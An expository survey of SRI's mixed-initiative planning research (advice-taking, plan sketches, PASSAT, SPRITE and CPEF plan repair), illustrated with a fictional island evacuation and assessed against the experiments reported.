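SOCAP's menus let an officer choose one operator or one truck at a time. An officer who wanted to keep injured people off a rough road would have had to watch for every decision involving that road. In the mid-1990s, Karen Myers of SRI began work on a way to give such an instruction once, in general terms, and have SIPE-2 apply it wherever it was relevant.

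In *Advisable Planning Systems*, Myers (1996) describes the project as making planners easier to use through "the metaphor of advice-taking". One module of the Advisable Planner accepts the user's instructions, and the planner follows them as it builds the plan. The advice lasts for one planning session, so a user can rule out a road without changing the stored operators. Many of the officers who saw SOCAP had asked for help changing its operators. Advice gave users some of the same control over what the program would consider, without the risk of adding a faulty operator.

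### Labels a user can refer to

A SIPE-2 operator contains variables with names like "location.1", which mean nothing to most users. Myers therefore added a layer of labels on top of the operators, which she calls a domain metatheory. Advice relies on two kinds of label:

- A **feature** marks what distinguishes an operator from others that could do the same job. In her travel-planning program, operators for getting from one place to another have features such as Air, Land and Water.
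- A **role** is the capacity in which an operator uses an object. The airline in one operator and the cruise ship in another both fill the role of Carrier.

Unlike a precondition, a feature doesn't restrict the planner by itself. It has an effect only when a user's advice refers to it.

### Advice about tasks, methods and roles

A user might want to influence what the plan has to do, how it does it, or which people and things it uses. The table gives an example of each on Pacifica.

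| Kind of advice | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task advice | What the plan must accomplish or include | Bring out the clinic's medicines as well |
| Method advice | Which approach the planner takes to a kind of task | Don't use helicopters for people who aren't injured |
| Role advice | Which person, vehicle or place fills a role | Don't use the direct road when moving injured people |

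In *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical Planners*, Myers (1996) concentrates on what she calls strategic advice, which concerns how to accomplish goals and actions. It includes both method and role advice. Her travel examples include avoiding flights between cities less than 200 miles apart (method) and staying in three-star hotels with private bathrooms while on holiday in Scotland (role).

Every piece of method or role advice begins with "use" or "don't use", names an approach or an object, and ends with a context, meaning the tasks to which it applies. In the hotel example, the context is any task that has the feature Vacation and has Scotland in the role of Location, so the same traveller could still camp in Wales.

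### Advice as a condition on decisions

Each decision in HTN planning expands one task and restricts or selects the objects involved. Advice is a condition on wedges, Myers's term for a task together with everything the planner derives from it.

Let *D* be all the decisions behind a plan. For method advice that begins with "don't use", the condition is roughly this (the notation is an illustration and not Myers's own):

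∀*c* ∈ *D*: Context(*c*) → ¬∃*d* ∈ Wedge(*c*): Advised(*d*)

For any decision *c* that fits the context of the advice, neither *c* nor any decision beneath it may use an approach the user has ruled out. If the advice begins with "use", at least one decision in the wedge must take the approach. Role advice applies the same idea to objects. Wherever the named role occurs in the wedge, the object that fills it must fit the user's description, or must not fit it if the advice begins with "don't use".

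The planner has to check the decisions because the finished list of actions may not contain enough information. For example, "Truck 1 drives from Abyss to Delta" doesn't show whether the truck is carrying injured people. Only the task that the drive came from contains that information.

Myers claims that her 1996 algorithm is sound, meaning that every plan it returns satisfies the advice, and complete, meaning that it finds such a plan if the operators allow one. A failure would then mean that the advice and the stored operators are incompatible. However, advice can't make up for a missing operator.

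### Keeping injured people off one road

Suppose that ten of the 50 people at Abyss are injured, and that a dispatcher considers the direct road to Delta too rough for them. The dispatcher gives the role advice from the table, and planning goes as follows:

1. The Advisable Planner puts the advice in its standard form: don't use the Abyss–Delta road in the role of Route for tasks with the feature Medical.
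2. SIPE-2 expands "clear Abyss" into two tasks, "move ten injured people" and "move 40 others".
3. It finds two operators for moving the injured. One uses a truck and has the features Medical and Land. The other uses a helicopter and has the features Medical and Air. Both fit the context, so the advice will apply whichever one SIPE-2 selects.
4. SIPE-2 selects the truck. The operator has a variable for the road, so the Advisable Planner adds a constraint that this variable can't stand for the Abyss–Delta road. The only road left goes through Barnacle and Calypso.
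5. SIPE-2 plans the trip for the other 40 people. Its operator doesn't have the feature Medical, so the direct road remains available.

Here the advice restricted a variable. Method advice applies earlier, when it filters the operators. If the dispatcher had ruled out land transport for the injured, SIPE-2 would have eliminated the truck operator at step 3, before considering any road.

The plan follows the advice but may not be quite what the dispatcher wanted. The round trip for the injured is now 270 units, instead of 130 by the direct road. If the operator treats the whole round trip as one medical task, the advice also keeps the empty truck off the direct road on its way to Abyss. The dispatcher probably wouldn't mind the empty truck taking that road, which would cut the trip to 200 units. But the dispatcher could make this distinction in the advice only if whoever wrote the operators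 had labelled the drive with passengers separately.

The labels therefore need some care. Myers argues that mistakes in them do less harm than mistakes in the operators, because the labels don't change which plans are valid. She acknowledges that mistakes in the labels can lead to unexpected plans or keep the planner from finding plans that satisfy the advice.

How easily a user would notice a missing label depends on the wording of the advice. If nobody gave the truck operator the feature Medical, the planner could send the injured down the rough road and still count the advice as satisfied. A missing label on the helicopter operator would be easier to detect if the dispatcher had asked for air transport, because the planner would then find no plan under strict enforcement.

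### Giving advice and changing it

Users could enter advice through forms that worked in any domain. SRI also built a natural language interface for the travel program and, for air campaigns, an editor that accepted a restricted subset of English. Myers (2000), in *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution*, explains that the editor's grammar was tied to one military scenario, so SRI had to change the geography and extend the grammar to use it in another.

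Early versions of the program had to generate the whole plan again when the user changed the advice, and the new plan might not keep the parts the user liked. SRI later let users add or remove advice after seeing a plan, and the program made the smallest set of changes that would satisfy the new advice. If the dispatcher heard about the rough road only after planning the evacuation, the program could reroute the injured and leave the Barnacle trips unchanged.

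This matters because people often find out what they want by looking at a plan, as the TRAINS group had argued. SRI also used the mechanism in CPEF to repair plans already under way. *PASSAT* (Myers, Tyson and colleagues, 2002) combined advice with plan sketches.

### When no plan satisfies all the advice

Under strict enforcement, the planner returns no plan if it can't satisfy every piece of advice, even when dropping one minor instruction would have made a plan possible. *Planning with Conflicting Advice* (Myers, 2000) presents two ways of dropping some of the advice.

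Suppose the dispatcher gives four pieces of advice about the injured at Abyss:

1. Use a truck.
2. Don't use the direct road.
3. Don't go through Calypso.
4. Don't drive them more than 60 units.

No plan can satisfy all four instructions. The direct road is 65 units long, and the other way to Delta is 135 units and goes through Calypso. A helicopter would satisfy every instruction except the first.

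The first method, soft enforcement, prefers choices that agree with the advice but disregards any advice that introduces a conflict. It produces a plan quickly, though it may drop more advice than necessary. In this example, SIPE-2 must choose a vehicle before a road. Only the first instruction concerns the vehicle, so SIPE-2 picks a truck. Either road then violates two of the other three instructions, so the plan satisfies two of the four.

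The alternative is local maxima search, which looks for a subset of the advice that the planner can satisfy. It tests subsets with strict enforcement, and the results improve as it gets more time. On Pacifica, the search might go like this:

- It starts with the first instruction and adds the second. A truck can satisfy both by going through Calypso.
- Adding either the third or the fourth makes planning fail. The search has reached a local maximum, a set it can't enlarge by adding one more piece.
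- It starts again from the fourth instruction and adds the second and third. The helicopter satisfies all three.

Four pieces of advice have only 16 subsets, so the program could try them all. Ten pieces have 1,024, and testing each subset requires an attempt at planning, so it makes sense to settle for a local maximum when time is short.

Myers's summary of the two methods doesn't mention ranking the advice by importance. A search that only maximised the number of instructions it satisfied would drop one about the safety of the injured to keep two about convenience. The order of decisions in soft enforcement can have a similar effect, because an early choice about something minor can make an important instruction impossible to follow later.

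The summary doesn't mention telling the user what the program has dropped, either. A dispatcher who had asked for a truck and received a helicopter plan would have to work out why. Eifler's thesis later took up this problem. Her program lets a user ask why a plan doesn't achieve something, and answers in the form "To satisfy Q you have to forgo A". It finds these answers by computing the smallest sets of goals that no plan can achieve together.

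The dispatcher's advice contains two such sets. The first instruction conflicts with the fourth, and it also conflicts with the second and third together. A dispatcher who saw both sets would know that giving up the truck removes every conflict, because the first instruction is in both. The dispatcher could then decide whether the truck mattered more than the other three instructions, a judgment that neither of Myers's methods can make.

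### What SRI's experiments measured

Myers tested how both methods traded computing time against the amount of advice satisfied. She reports in her summary that soft enforcement produced suboptimal results quickly, and that local maxima search did better the longer it ran. The summary gives no figures for either method and doesn't mention any users. The comparison didn't need users, because a researcher can write the advice or have a program generate it.

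These experiments can help someone choose between the two methods, but they don't show whether advice makes plans better. A plan that satisfies nine out of ten pieces of advice can still be poor if the advice was poor or the tenth piece was the important one. The summary reports no measure of plan quality other than how much of the advice was satisfied.

SRI also tested a related technique that used the labels to produce plans with differences a user would care about. In the travel program, each feature has a rank on measures such as affordability and comfort. To generate two plans, the program divides each measure into a high part and a low part. It might then bias one plan towards cheap, uncomfortable choices and the other towards expensive, comfortable ones. On Pacifica, an affordability measure might lead to one plan that uses trucks and another that uses helicopters.

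The biases only change the order in which the planner considers its options, so they can't make a problem unsolvable as strict advice can. Myers reports that in experiments she published with Lee in 1999, the method reliably produced a range of plans that differed in meaningful ways. "Meaningful" here depends on measures that engineers had written down, and it would take a separate test to find out whether the people choosing between the plans cared about those differences. Myers had not yet tried using the measures in advice, for example to ask for the most comfortable transport available.

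### Strategies from 36 people

Unlike SRI's, the experiment by Kim and colleagues tested whether high-level instructions from people lead to better plans. As described earlier, the 36 participants' strategies reduced the cost of the planner's solutions, except on the simplest problems.

The experimenters translated the strategies into preferences, each with a penalty for breaking it. The planner minimised the cost of the plan plus any penalties. The experimenters set the total penalty for a strategy at 20% of the estimated cost of the problem. On a problem with an estimated cost of 1,000, the planner would keep to the strategy unless breaking it saved more than 200. The experimenters removed the penalties before comparing the plans, so following the strategy did not in itself give a plan an advantage.

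This is a third way to handle instructions that the planner can't or shouldn't follow. A planner that strictly enforced an impossible strategy would have returned no plan, but these planners could accept the penalty and continue planning. As a check, the experimenters invented impossible strategies, and the planners correctly rejected them.

Participants needed about six minutes to develop a strategy, and the experimenters needed about three to translate it. The planner ran for 30 minutes whether or not it had a strategy. Kim and colleagues also tried 60 and 120 minutes, and the advantage of having a strategy persisted. Most participants were students, and they were seeing the problems for the first time. Six of the 72 plans they made themselves were invalid, but the strategies behind these plans still helped the planner find lower-cost solutions.

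The experimenters did more than translate sentences. For 13 of the 53 usable strategies, they changed what the planner was minimising, for example by including the number of flights. For 15, they had to add a new quantity to the problem description, such as a count of how often a satellite calibrated its instruments. A user working alone would need a program that could do the same. The measured gain also applies only to strategies clear enough to translate.

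Kim and colleagues found that the strategies made the planner's solutions more like the participants' own. The share of a participant's actions that also appeared in the planner's solution doubled from 12% to 24% on one flight problem, but barely changed on the simplest satellite problem, from 58% to 59%. The researchers suggest that people would find plans like their own easier to understand, but didn't test this.

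Kim and colleagues varied the planner's penalty for breaking a strategy from 1% to 50% of the estimated cost and got similar plans, probably because nearly all the strategies were useful. If a 1% penalty was enough to make the planner follow a strategy, doing so seldom raised the plan's cost much. The strategies seem to have worked mainly as hints that helped the planner find low-cost plans it would otherwise have missed.

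The participants were also trying to minimise cost. Whoever had the lowest-cost plan on a problem won $25, so participants had little reason to ask for anything else. The dispatcher's advice about the rough road, by contrast, gives the injured an easier ride but adds 140 units of driving, which makes the plan worse if measured by distance alone. The experiment therefore supports using people's strategies to help a planner search, but it provides much less evidence about Myers's other purpose, getting the planner to respect preferences that its measure of cost leaves out.

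### Was this the first such test?

Kim and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first work "to propose and empirically demonstrate" the potential benefits of building users' strategies into a domain-independent planner (one not written for a particular kind of problem). Elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge that Myers had introduced the idea in 1996, so only the demonstration was new. They also say that nobody had evaluated the benefits of her approach at the time.

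That is a fair description of 1996, but Myers published her experiments on conflicting advice four years later, and Kim and colleagues don't cite them. The phrase "domain-independent" doesn't clearly separate the two projects either. SRI used SIPE-2 for both a brewery and military operations, although somebody had to write operators containing expert knowledge for each. The planners Kim and colleagues used needed only a standard description of the possible actions.

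Myers's experiments measured how much advice a planner could satisfy in a given time. Kim and colleagues seem to have been the first to measure whether people's strategies lowered the cost of the plan. Their claim to be first does not seem to hold for the idea of giving a planner high-level strategies, or for experiments on planners that accept them.

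## Plan sketches: completing and correcting a human outline

Advice is useful when a person knows what kind of plan they want. Sometimes they have already decided on parts of the plan itself, and can give the program a partial outline called a plan sketch. For example, a dispatcher on Pacifica might know only that truck 1 should go to Abyss and that everyone must leave Barnacle. The program works out which larger plan these parts could belong to, then fills in the rest.

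The dispatcher's two pieces come from different levels of the task hierarchy. Evacuating Barnacle is close to the top, while an HTN planner would reach the truck's drive only near the end. Critics of SOCAP had objected that people do not devise courses of action level by level. The approach in *Abductive Completion of Plan Sketches* (Myers, 1997) let users mix levels in one outline.

### From sketched actions up to a goal

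The dispatcher has not stated a goal for the planner to expand, so Myers's method starts with abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. The program looks for sets of goals that could explain the sketched actions. It then plans downwards from those goals in the usual way, but accepts only plans that comply with the sketch.

Here is an illustration with two sketched actions:

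- Truck 1 drives from Delta to Abyss.
- Evacuate Barnacle.

Suppose the stored operators include evacuating the island, treating injured people in their own towns, and responding to a gas leak. Completing the sketch would go roughly like this:

1. The program starts with the drive. It could be part of a trip to collect people from Abyss, which is part of evacuating the island. It could also be part of a delivery of medical supplies, which is part of treating the injured.
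2. Evacuating Barnacle could be part of evacuating the island or of responding to a gas leak in the town.
3. Two explanations for each action make four combinations. Evacuating the island explains both actions at once, and every other combination needs two separate goals.
4. The program takes evacuating the island as the goal and expands it. A helicopter could clear Abyss, but that plan would leave out the sketched drive, so the program picks the operator that uses a truck and assigns truck 1. It adds the fuelling, the loading, the drive back and the unloading.
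5. The sketch leaves the transport for Barnacle open, so the program can choose trucks or a helicopter.
6. It adds the flight out from Delta, which the dispatcher never mentioned.

The dispatcher has settled one detail in the sketch and left the others to the planner. If the program uses only the two trucks, 12 of the 24 possible departure sequences remain.

Working upwards can produce far too many explanations. Kautz, who studied plan recognition (inferring someone's plan from some of its actions), points out that even if a plan contains an action, the action only "may" imply the plan. He writes that rules of this kind generate "staggering numbers" of possible plans. If each of ten sketched actions had three explanations, there would be 59,049 combinations. His own method is to find the simplest plans that explain the actions and conclude only what those plans have in common.

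On Pacifica, this would favour evacuating the island, because that one goal explains everything. The dispatcher might still have been thinking of a gas leak. But unlike a program that watches someone from a distance, a planner completing a sketch can ask the person who drew it.

Myers built a prototype and applied it to military crisis planning. Her summary reports that application but no measurements of people using it.

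### When no legal plan contains the sketch

The early work on sketches assumed that every sketch was valid. A valid sketch has at least one legal completion, which is a complete plan that includes everything in the sketch and that the stored operators allow. For example, if no operator covers two stops, a sketch in which truck 1 collects people from both towns on one journey has no legal completion.

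The assumption is likely to fail when a sketch would be most useful. People have most reason to spell out part of a plan when they know something the operators leave out. If the planner simply rejected the sketch, the dispatcher wouldn't know whether the idea was bad or the library was incomplete.

Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2003), in *A Mixed-initiative Framework for Robust Plan Sketching*, dropped the assumption. Their algorithms interpret and repair sketches that have either of these problems:

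- **A violated applicability condition.** The sketched action fits an operator, but something that must be true before the planner can use that operator is false.
- **An extraneous action.** The action has no place in the plan that would explain the rest of the sketch.

Suppose mud has closed the direct road to Abyss, and the dispatcher sketches three actions: truck 1 takes that road to Abyss, everyone leaves Barnacle, and doctors open a clinic at Calypso. A program that tolerates faults can interpret this sketch in several ways.

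| Goal that might explain the sketch | Violated condition | Extraneous action |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the island | The direct road must be open | The clinic |
| Treat the injured in their own towns | The direct road must be open | The evacuation of Barnacle |
| Both of these | The direct road must be open | None |

Counting the faults in each of these readings can help decide which to show first, but it is a poor basis for letting the program choose one. The count would favour pursuing both goals, a plan that would open clinics in towns that everyone is about to leave. The dispatcher may have wanted a clinic only at Calypso, to treat people on the long road from Barnacle to Delta, and none of the stored goals describes that.

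*Mixed-initiative Planning in PASSAT*, by Myers, Jarvis and colleagues, describes SRI's implementation, in which the program identifies the problems and suggests possible repairs, and the human planner decides what to do about them. For the closed road, the dispatcher could send the truck the long way round or, if the driver has just reported that the mud is gone, keep the direct road and tell the program to disregard the condition. The dispatcher could also keep the clinic in the plan as an extra task.

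The program may also find several ways to expand a sketch. Each expansion includes the sketch and everything that follows from it, but leaves other choices open. The user picks one expansion to continue with, which is difficult if they are long and mostly alike. As future work, Myers proposed using the labels behind advice to summarize only the important differences, for instance that one travel plan uses hotels and another uses camping. On Pacifica, the difference might be that one expansion clears Barnacle by truck and another by helicopter.

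### PASSAT: the person writes the plan

The 2003 method was part of PASSAT, short for Plan-Authoring System based on Sketches, Advice, and Templates. In PASSAT, the user builds the plan in a web browser and can hand parts of it to an automated planner, whereas in SOCAP the planner built the plan and an officer could take over some of its choices.

SRI designed PASSAT mainly for special operations missions, such as rescuing hostages, for which SRI thought nobody could write down all the relevant knowledge. PASSAT's templates have the same function as HTN operators. They contain standard procedures and earlier plans for similar tasks, and users can apply as many or as few as they like.

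An agenda, similar to O-Plan's, lists the decisions still to make. It has three kinds of entry:

| Agenda entry | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Expand a task | Apply a template, write the subtasks by hand, sketch a solution, or drop the task |
| Choose a value for a variable | Pick from the values that satisfy the constraints, supply a different one, or mark some as unacceptable |
| Resolve a constraint | Tell the program to disregard a constraint that the plan doesn't satisfy |

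Suppose the user applies a template to the task "evacuate Barnacle". The template has two truck trips, a variable for each truck and a condition that the road is open. PASSAT matches the task to the template's purpose and fills in "Barnacle" wherever the template has a town. It removes the original task from the agenda and adds both trips and both choices of truck. It also checks the condition and flags it as unsatisfied if the road is closed.

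The user can override the constraint and carry on. Myers and colleagues give three reasons for doing so: the user has more recent information, the constraint is too strict for the situation, or the user wants to explore a what-if scenario. An override needs a note of the reason, like the annotations in I-N-C-A, because a plan based on fresh news about the road may be ready to carry out, while a what-if plan is only safe to study.

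Advice also works differently in PASSAT than in the Advisable Planner. The user can say, for example, that the plan should have no more than three landing zones, or that each should be less than a mile from the hostages. PASSAT applies this advice to the user's own changes as well as to the automated planner's. If the user adds a fourth landing zone, PASSAT notifies them and adds the issue to the agenda. The user can drop the advice if necessary, so it acts as a reminder of what they wanted earlier.

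This gives people much more freedom than SOCAP's menus did, but it also removes a safeguard, because a user's careless override of the program's knowledge looks much the same as a well-informed one.

### Too many decisions for one person

In the Barnacle example, one decision added four more to the agenda. Users can sort and filter the agenda, but on a large plan it could still grow very long. Wolverton (2004), in *Prioritizing Planning Decisions in Real-World Plan Authoring*, warns that giving people more of the decisions may overwhelm them. He added two ways of ranking decisions to PASSAT:

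- The commitment-based method gives priority to decisions that eliminate the most later ones. Choosing a helicopter for Barnacle comes early, for instance, because it makes the choice of truck and road unnecessary.
- The experience-based method follows the order in which people made similar decisions in earlier planning sessions.

Both methods are plausible, but they may draw the user's attention to the wrong decision. Making a decision that eliminates many others saves work but also closes off many options, so the user may want more information first. What people usually did first in past sessions may be a bad guide in an unusual emergency. No fixed ordering rule had worked well for O-Plan on every problem either.

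The claims for PASSAT itself are based on a working system. Myers, Jarvis and colleagues (2004) say in the summary of the project's final report, *Plan Authoring Based on Sketches, Advice and Templates*, that PASSAT lets a user "quickly develop plans" that draw on past experience. The summary gives no times, and the description of the system's features doesn't report any trial with special operations planners. The design is still a convincing answer to the problem of incomplete templates.

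### SPRITE: learning templates from finished plans

Somebody still had to write PASSAT's templates. The *Guest editors' introduction* to a collection on planning with templates describes them as a way to adapt general planning algorithms to many kinds of problem, and as a starting point for new ones. SRI went on building mixed-initiative planners. *Neptune* (Berry, Bulka and colleagues, 2008) describes one in which the user, a planner and a scheduler each respond to the others' changes until the result is acceptable.

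A more recent SRI project makes templates from plans that people have finished. *SPRITE* (Gervasio, Myers and colleagues, 2023) presents it as an addition to AMPT, the Advanced Multi-echelon Planning Tool, which lets military planners build plans that other software can read. Planners otherwise tend to record their plans afterwards in PowerPoint, Excel or Word. However, entering a plan in AMPT takes a long time, and the user still has to know what it should contain.

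SPRITE replaces the particulars of a plan with variables. Gervasio and colleagues illustrate this with a trip to a conference. The traveller flies in, drives to a hotel, stays there and later drives from the hotel to the conference. Because the same hotel appears in all three places, the template uses one variable for it, so a new traveller can't accidentally drive to one hotel and stay at another. SPRITE also keeps:

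- the type of each resource, such as a flight, a rental car or a hotel
- the timing of events relative to one another
- the positions of events relative to one another
- relationships between the things in the plan, such as that the arrival airport is the closest one to the conference city.

Relationships between the objects in a plan can save the user a lot of typing. In a naval example, an aircraft carrier, a squadron of destroyers and an air wing each take part in a show of force. SPRITE finds that all three belong to the same carrier strike group. When a user names another group, SPRITE fills in that group's carrier, squadron and air wing. In another example, the same event occurs once for each of six destroyers in a squadron. SPRITE turns these events into a loop, so a squadron of four ships gets four events.

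These rules copy the pattern of a plan without the reasons for it. Suppose a truck drives 65 units to Abyss in 65 minutes and starts loading as soon as it arrives. If a user applied the template to Barnacle, which is 95 units from Delta, and nothing recalculated the drive, loading would start half an hour before the truck arrived. Gervasio and colleagues acknowledge that timing often depends on conditions and effects, conflicts between events and other background knowledge. Prodigy/Analogy stored reasons with its plans so that it could handle changes like this one.

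SRI held three sessions with users between December 2020 and September 2022. The sessions suggested that templates could help people get started, make them less likely to forget a task, and let them benefit from other people's expertise. Usability needs included standard terms, better search and the ability to edit templates. SPRITE lets users change when an event starts, how long it lasts and which resources it uses.

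### What nine participants did with SPRITE

Gervasio and colleagues then tested whether templates saved time and effort. Nine people each created a simple plan and a complex plan by hand in AMPT, and one of each with templates. They had five to ten minutes of training before using each method, and the experimenters balanced the order of the conditions. The participants were relative novices, so they received a specification of each plan and only had to enter it.

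The simple plan was a photo exercise with seven events. The photograph was at 16:00. The ships had to start moving into position an hour and 45 minutes earlier and join up an hour before that, with a communications check 15 minutes before they joined up. Someone entering this by hand has to work out start times of 14:15, 13:15 and 13:00, but a template that stores the intervals can calculate them automatically. The complex plan, a live-fire exercise, had 12 events and added locations and movements between them.

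With templates, participants needed significantly less time and fewer mouse clicks, and the complex plan took no more effort than the simple one. All the errors were in plans people made by hand.

This experiment is better evidence than the published demonstrations of sketching, because the same people did the task both ways. It tested only data entry, so the participants didn't have to decide what the exercise should include, notice that a template was unsuitable or change it for an unusual situation. Nine people are enough to detect a large saving in clicks, but the experiment can't show whether officers using templates would make better plans, and they might also copy an old plan's mistakes more quickly.

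Gervasio and colleagues planned further classified experiments with fleet operators in fiscal year 2024. They also proposed recommending templates automatically and connecting a large language model to the planning system so that people could plan in ordinary language. An officer could then outline an exercise in a few sentences, much as the dispatcher sketched the evacuation, and the program would again have to infer which larger plan the officer had in mind.

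## CPEF: planning, execution and repair under human direction

SRI's Continuous Planning and Execution Framework (CPEF) made a plan for an air campaign, tracked its progress and repaired it when something went wrong. A person could direct each stage. SPRITE and PASSAT helped people only with writing plans.

In SRI's final report on the project, Myers says plans for such campaigns have to be "living" plans, because news contradicts the planners' assumptions and some actions fail. At the start of a conflict, nobody can say exactly what final state the plan should reach, so detailed plans for the distant future would be mostly guesswork.

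### Following a plan that other people carry out

Unlike a robot's controller, which can turn the wheels itself, CPEF made plans for pilots and intelligence staff and could only track what they did. Myers calls this indirect execution. Reports might come in late or not at all, and giving people new instructions could be slow and expensive.

CPEF processed reports on actions in the order the actions appeared in the plan. Each report gave an action's outcome as success, failure or unknown. If truck 1 had to refuel before driving to Abyss, CPEF would not process a report of its arrival until it had an outcome for the refuelling. Myers wanted a version that could respond to reports in any order, but SRI had not built one.

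PLEXUS, a later Lockheed Martin program, handled missing reports differently. It marked an action as complete once the next one had begun (McCormick, Belov and colleagues, 2010, *Plan Maintenance for Continuous Execution Management*). Once the truck was reported on the road, PLEXUS would therefore mark refuelling as complete. This keeps the plan up to date, but it could hide a skipped step if the truck had left without enough fuel.

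McCormick and colleagues also say it is unclear how CPEF detected from observations that a plan had gone off course. This was mostly done by a human assessor, who judged what the outcomes of individual missions, as reported to the program, meant for the campaign. Myers expected other software to take over some of this work later.

### The programs inside CPEF

SIPE-2 generated and repaired the plans, and the Advisable Planner applied the user's instructions. Most of the other parts ran on the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), an SRI program for controlling activities as they happen.

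PRS has current facts, goals and a library of procedures. Each procedure serves a certain goal or responds to a certain event. When a new fact or goal arrives, PRS picks a suitable procedure and starts it, interrupting other work if necessary. PRS mainly reacts, using procedures written in advance, whereas SIPE-2 plans ahead. Wilkins and Myers report in *Integrating Planning and Reactive Control* that PRS could detect and recover from most possible malfunctions in the Space Shuttle's thruster system.

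The Plan Manager, which ran on PRS, tied the parts of CPEF together. These were the main messages:

| From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|
| User | Planner | Objectives and advice |
| User | Plan Manager | News, and judgements about how the plan is going |
| Plan Manager | Planner | Requests for plans |
| Planner | Plan Server | Plans to store, so that other programs can look them up |
| Plan Manager | Plan Repair | Requests to fix a plan |
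| Plan Repair | Planner | The changes needed |
| Plan Manager | Simulator | Orders to start or abandon a simulated plan |
| Simulator | Plan Manager | The outcome of each action |

Users had to work with each program through its own windows. Myers wanted a single interface for all of them.

### What CPEF watched for

CPEF used monitors, which are rules that link an event to a response. Here are the three main kinds, with examples from Pacifica:

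- A failure monitor responds when something goes wrong during the plan. If both trips to Barnacle fail, repair the plan.
- A knowledge monitor waits for information that a decision needs. When the weather forecast arrives, choose between the truck and the helicopter.
- An assumption monitor checks a fact that the plan relies on. If the direct road to Abyss closes, repair the plan.

Users could write monitors, and CPEF also generated assumption monitors automatically. It went through the decisions behind a finished plan and collected the conditions that had to hold for SIPE-2 to use each operator. It left out conditions that could not change and those that an earlier action in the plan would bring about. For the trip to Abyss, it would keep "the direct road is open" but drop the distance to Abyss, which is fixed, and "the truck has fuel", because the plan already includes refuelling.

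The engineers decided in advance which of the remaining conditions mattered and whether the system would respond by alerting the user, repairing the plan or starting a standard procedure. A commander who wanted to hear about every closed road would have had to rely on the engineers' choices or add a monitor.

### When a failure matters

CPEF did not always repair a plan when an action failed. Good planners often include spare missions, so CPEF could wait until several related actions had failed, which Myers calls an aggregate failure.

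Suppose a plan has ten missions against the same air defences, each with an independent 10% chance of failure. At least one will fail about 65% of the time, but more than two will fail only about 7% of the time. If the plan can spare two missions, a rule that reacts to every failure will cause a lot of unnecessary replanning.

Conversely, every mission may succeed and the commander may still judge that the enemy's defences are too strong to send in more aircraft. Myers calls this an unattributable failure, because no action or assumption is to blame. In CPEF, only a person could identify such a failure, so the commander could reject a plan that was working according to the program's records.

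### From a failed breach to a new plan

SRI's demonstration script is set on a fictional island called Cyberland. The plan is to open a gap in the enemy's air defences in the Sentani sector, but bad weather keeps many aircraft from attacking. The table shows the steps from detecting this failure to repairing the plan.

| Stage | What CPEF does | The user's part |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Receives a message that the attempt to open the gap has failed | Enters the message |
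| Wait | Follows the plan until it reaches the step that checks the gap | None |
| Diagnosis | Ties the failure to that step and requests a repair | None |
| Choice | Offers to ignore the problem, repair the plan automatically or take advice | Asked: chooses to give advice |
| Advice | Displays the advice already in force | Asked: adds a second gap, in the Rockatoon sector |
| Repair | Changes the plan to follow the advice, which takes several minutes | Obeyed, and told about progress in a window |
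| Switch | Loads the new plan and matches it to what has already happened | Not asked to approve it |
| End | Lists the failures and the responses to them | Told |

The message to CPEF reports only that the attempt failed, not what the weather was. The user supplies the important part of the diagnosis by choosing Rockatoon, where the weather is better. An automatic repair might have sent more aircraft into the same clouds.

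The user cannot check how SIPE-2 has interpreted this advice before the new plan takes effect. O-Plan's proposal to separate authority to plan from authority to act would have let a commander hold the plan back.

Two other events in the script involve even less consultation. In one, intelligence locates enemy missiles within range of the aircraft carrier *Kennedy*. An assumption monitor requests a repair, SIPE-2 adds an air patrol to protect the ship, and CPEF loads the new plan. The repair takes about a minute. In the other, a pilot is shot down, and a monitor someone wrote in advance starts a search-and-rescue mission alongside the main plan.

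Speed is important in both cases, and few commanders would object to rescuing a pilot. But the patrol uses aircraft that a commander might want elsewhere. In the script, the response attached to an event determines whether CPEF consults the user, and nothing in the script accounts for how important the decision is.

### Changing as little as possible

CPEF used conservative repair, which changes as little of the plan as possible, much as TRIPS tried to do when users added to a plan. The basic methods came from SIPE-2, and SRI had worked on them for years. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) had already presented a general set of actions for changing a plan after an error.

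If the direct road to Abyss closes, a repair goes roughly like this:

1. SIPE-2 finds the task where the trouble started, which is the truck trip to Abyss.
2. It removes everything it had derived from that task, including the drive and the loading. The Barnacle trips stay in the plan.
3. It plans the trip again, this time by the long road.
4. If that road is closed too, it moves up to the larger task, "evacuate Abyss", and tries a helicopter. It continues upwards until it finds a task it can replan.

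SRI extended these methods to handle operators that create one task for each item on a list, such as "defend every threatened place". The repair added a task when a new place came under threat and removed it when the threat disappeared. A repair of this kind added the patrol for the *Kennedy* to the plan.

Users could change the result by giving advice about the repair. They could also select any task in the plan and have SIPE-2 replace everything beneath it, which let them deal with unattributable failures. A dispatcher who thought the long road too slow could have the whole evacuation of Abyss replanned and advise the program to use a helicopter, even though a smaller change would have repaired the plan.

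The smallest change to a plan is also not always the easiest to carry out. Swapping two truck trips changes the plan very little but may mean calling back a driver who is almost at Abyss, while an extra helicopter flight adds several actions but might not disturb anyone. Myers acknowledges that most work on plan repair had ignored the difficulty of switching from one plan to another.

CPEF could handle only one failure at a time. If another occurred during a repair, it had to wait, and some repairs took several minutes. Myers wanted CPEF to be able to interrupt a repair and take the new failure into account.

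### How Cypress changed a plan in progress

While CPEF repaired one part of a plan, people could carry on with the rest. SRI had first developed this ability, asynchronous replanning, in an earlier system, Cypress, which also combined SIPE-2 with PRS. *Planning in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* (Wilkins, Myers and colleagues, 1994) describes Cypress as part of the ARPA-Rome initiative.

The difficulty is that the situation has changed by the time the new plan is ready. Cypress handled this in five steps:

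1. PRS found that part of the plan had failed and that none of its own procedures could fix it.
2. It sent SIPE-2 the current facts, the failed goal and the last action completed on each parallel branch of the plan.
3. SIPE-2 revised the plan while PRS continued with the unaffected branches.
4. SIPE-2 returned the new plan with a "node map". For each old action that had changed or disappeared and might be in progress, the map gave a place to resume in the new plan.
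5. PRS stopped the activities on the map and resumed at those places. Everything else continued without interruption.

Suppose the direct road closes while truck 1 is taking on fuel for the 130-unit round trip to Abyss. The new route is 270 units, so the map links the old refuelling to one for the longer distance. Truck 2 is loading students at Barnacle. That task has not changed, so it isn't on the map and continues.

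SRI also had to stop SIPE-2 from returning the same plan after an action failed. The action's preconditions might still be true, so the planner could choose it again. SRI therefore blocked the operator that had put the failed action in the plan.

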